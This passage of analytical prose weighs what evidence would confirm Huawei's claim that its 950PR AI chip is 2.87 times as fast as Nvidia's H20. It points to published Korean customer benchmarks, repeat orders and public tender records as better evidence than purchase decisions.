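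A company's decision to buy or refuse the chip would not show whether Huawei's performance claim is true either. A company could believe the claim and still refuse because of US export rules or the cost of moving its software. Another could find that the 950PR was only 1.7 times as fast as the H20 and buy it anyway because it was available and cheap enough. Most Korean buyers don't need to judge how much faster it is than the H20, because the H20 isn't among the chips they are considering.

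A published test by a Korean customer would be far better evidence, especially if it gave the model, the prompt and answer lengths, and the waiting times. A repeat order would also help, because a company that buys more chips after several months of use has presumably found them good enough for its work. But it would be better evidence that the product is useful than that the 2.87 figure is correct. Such evidence is most likely to appear first from public institutions, because South Korea publishes government tenders and contract awards online.
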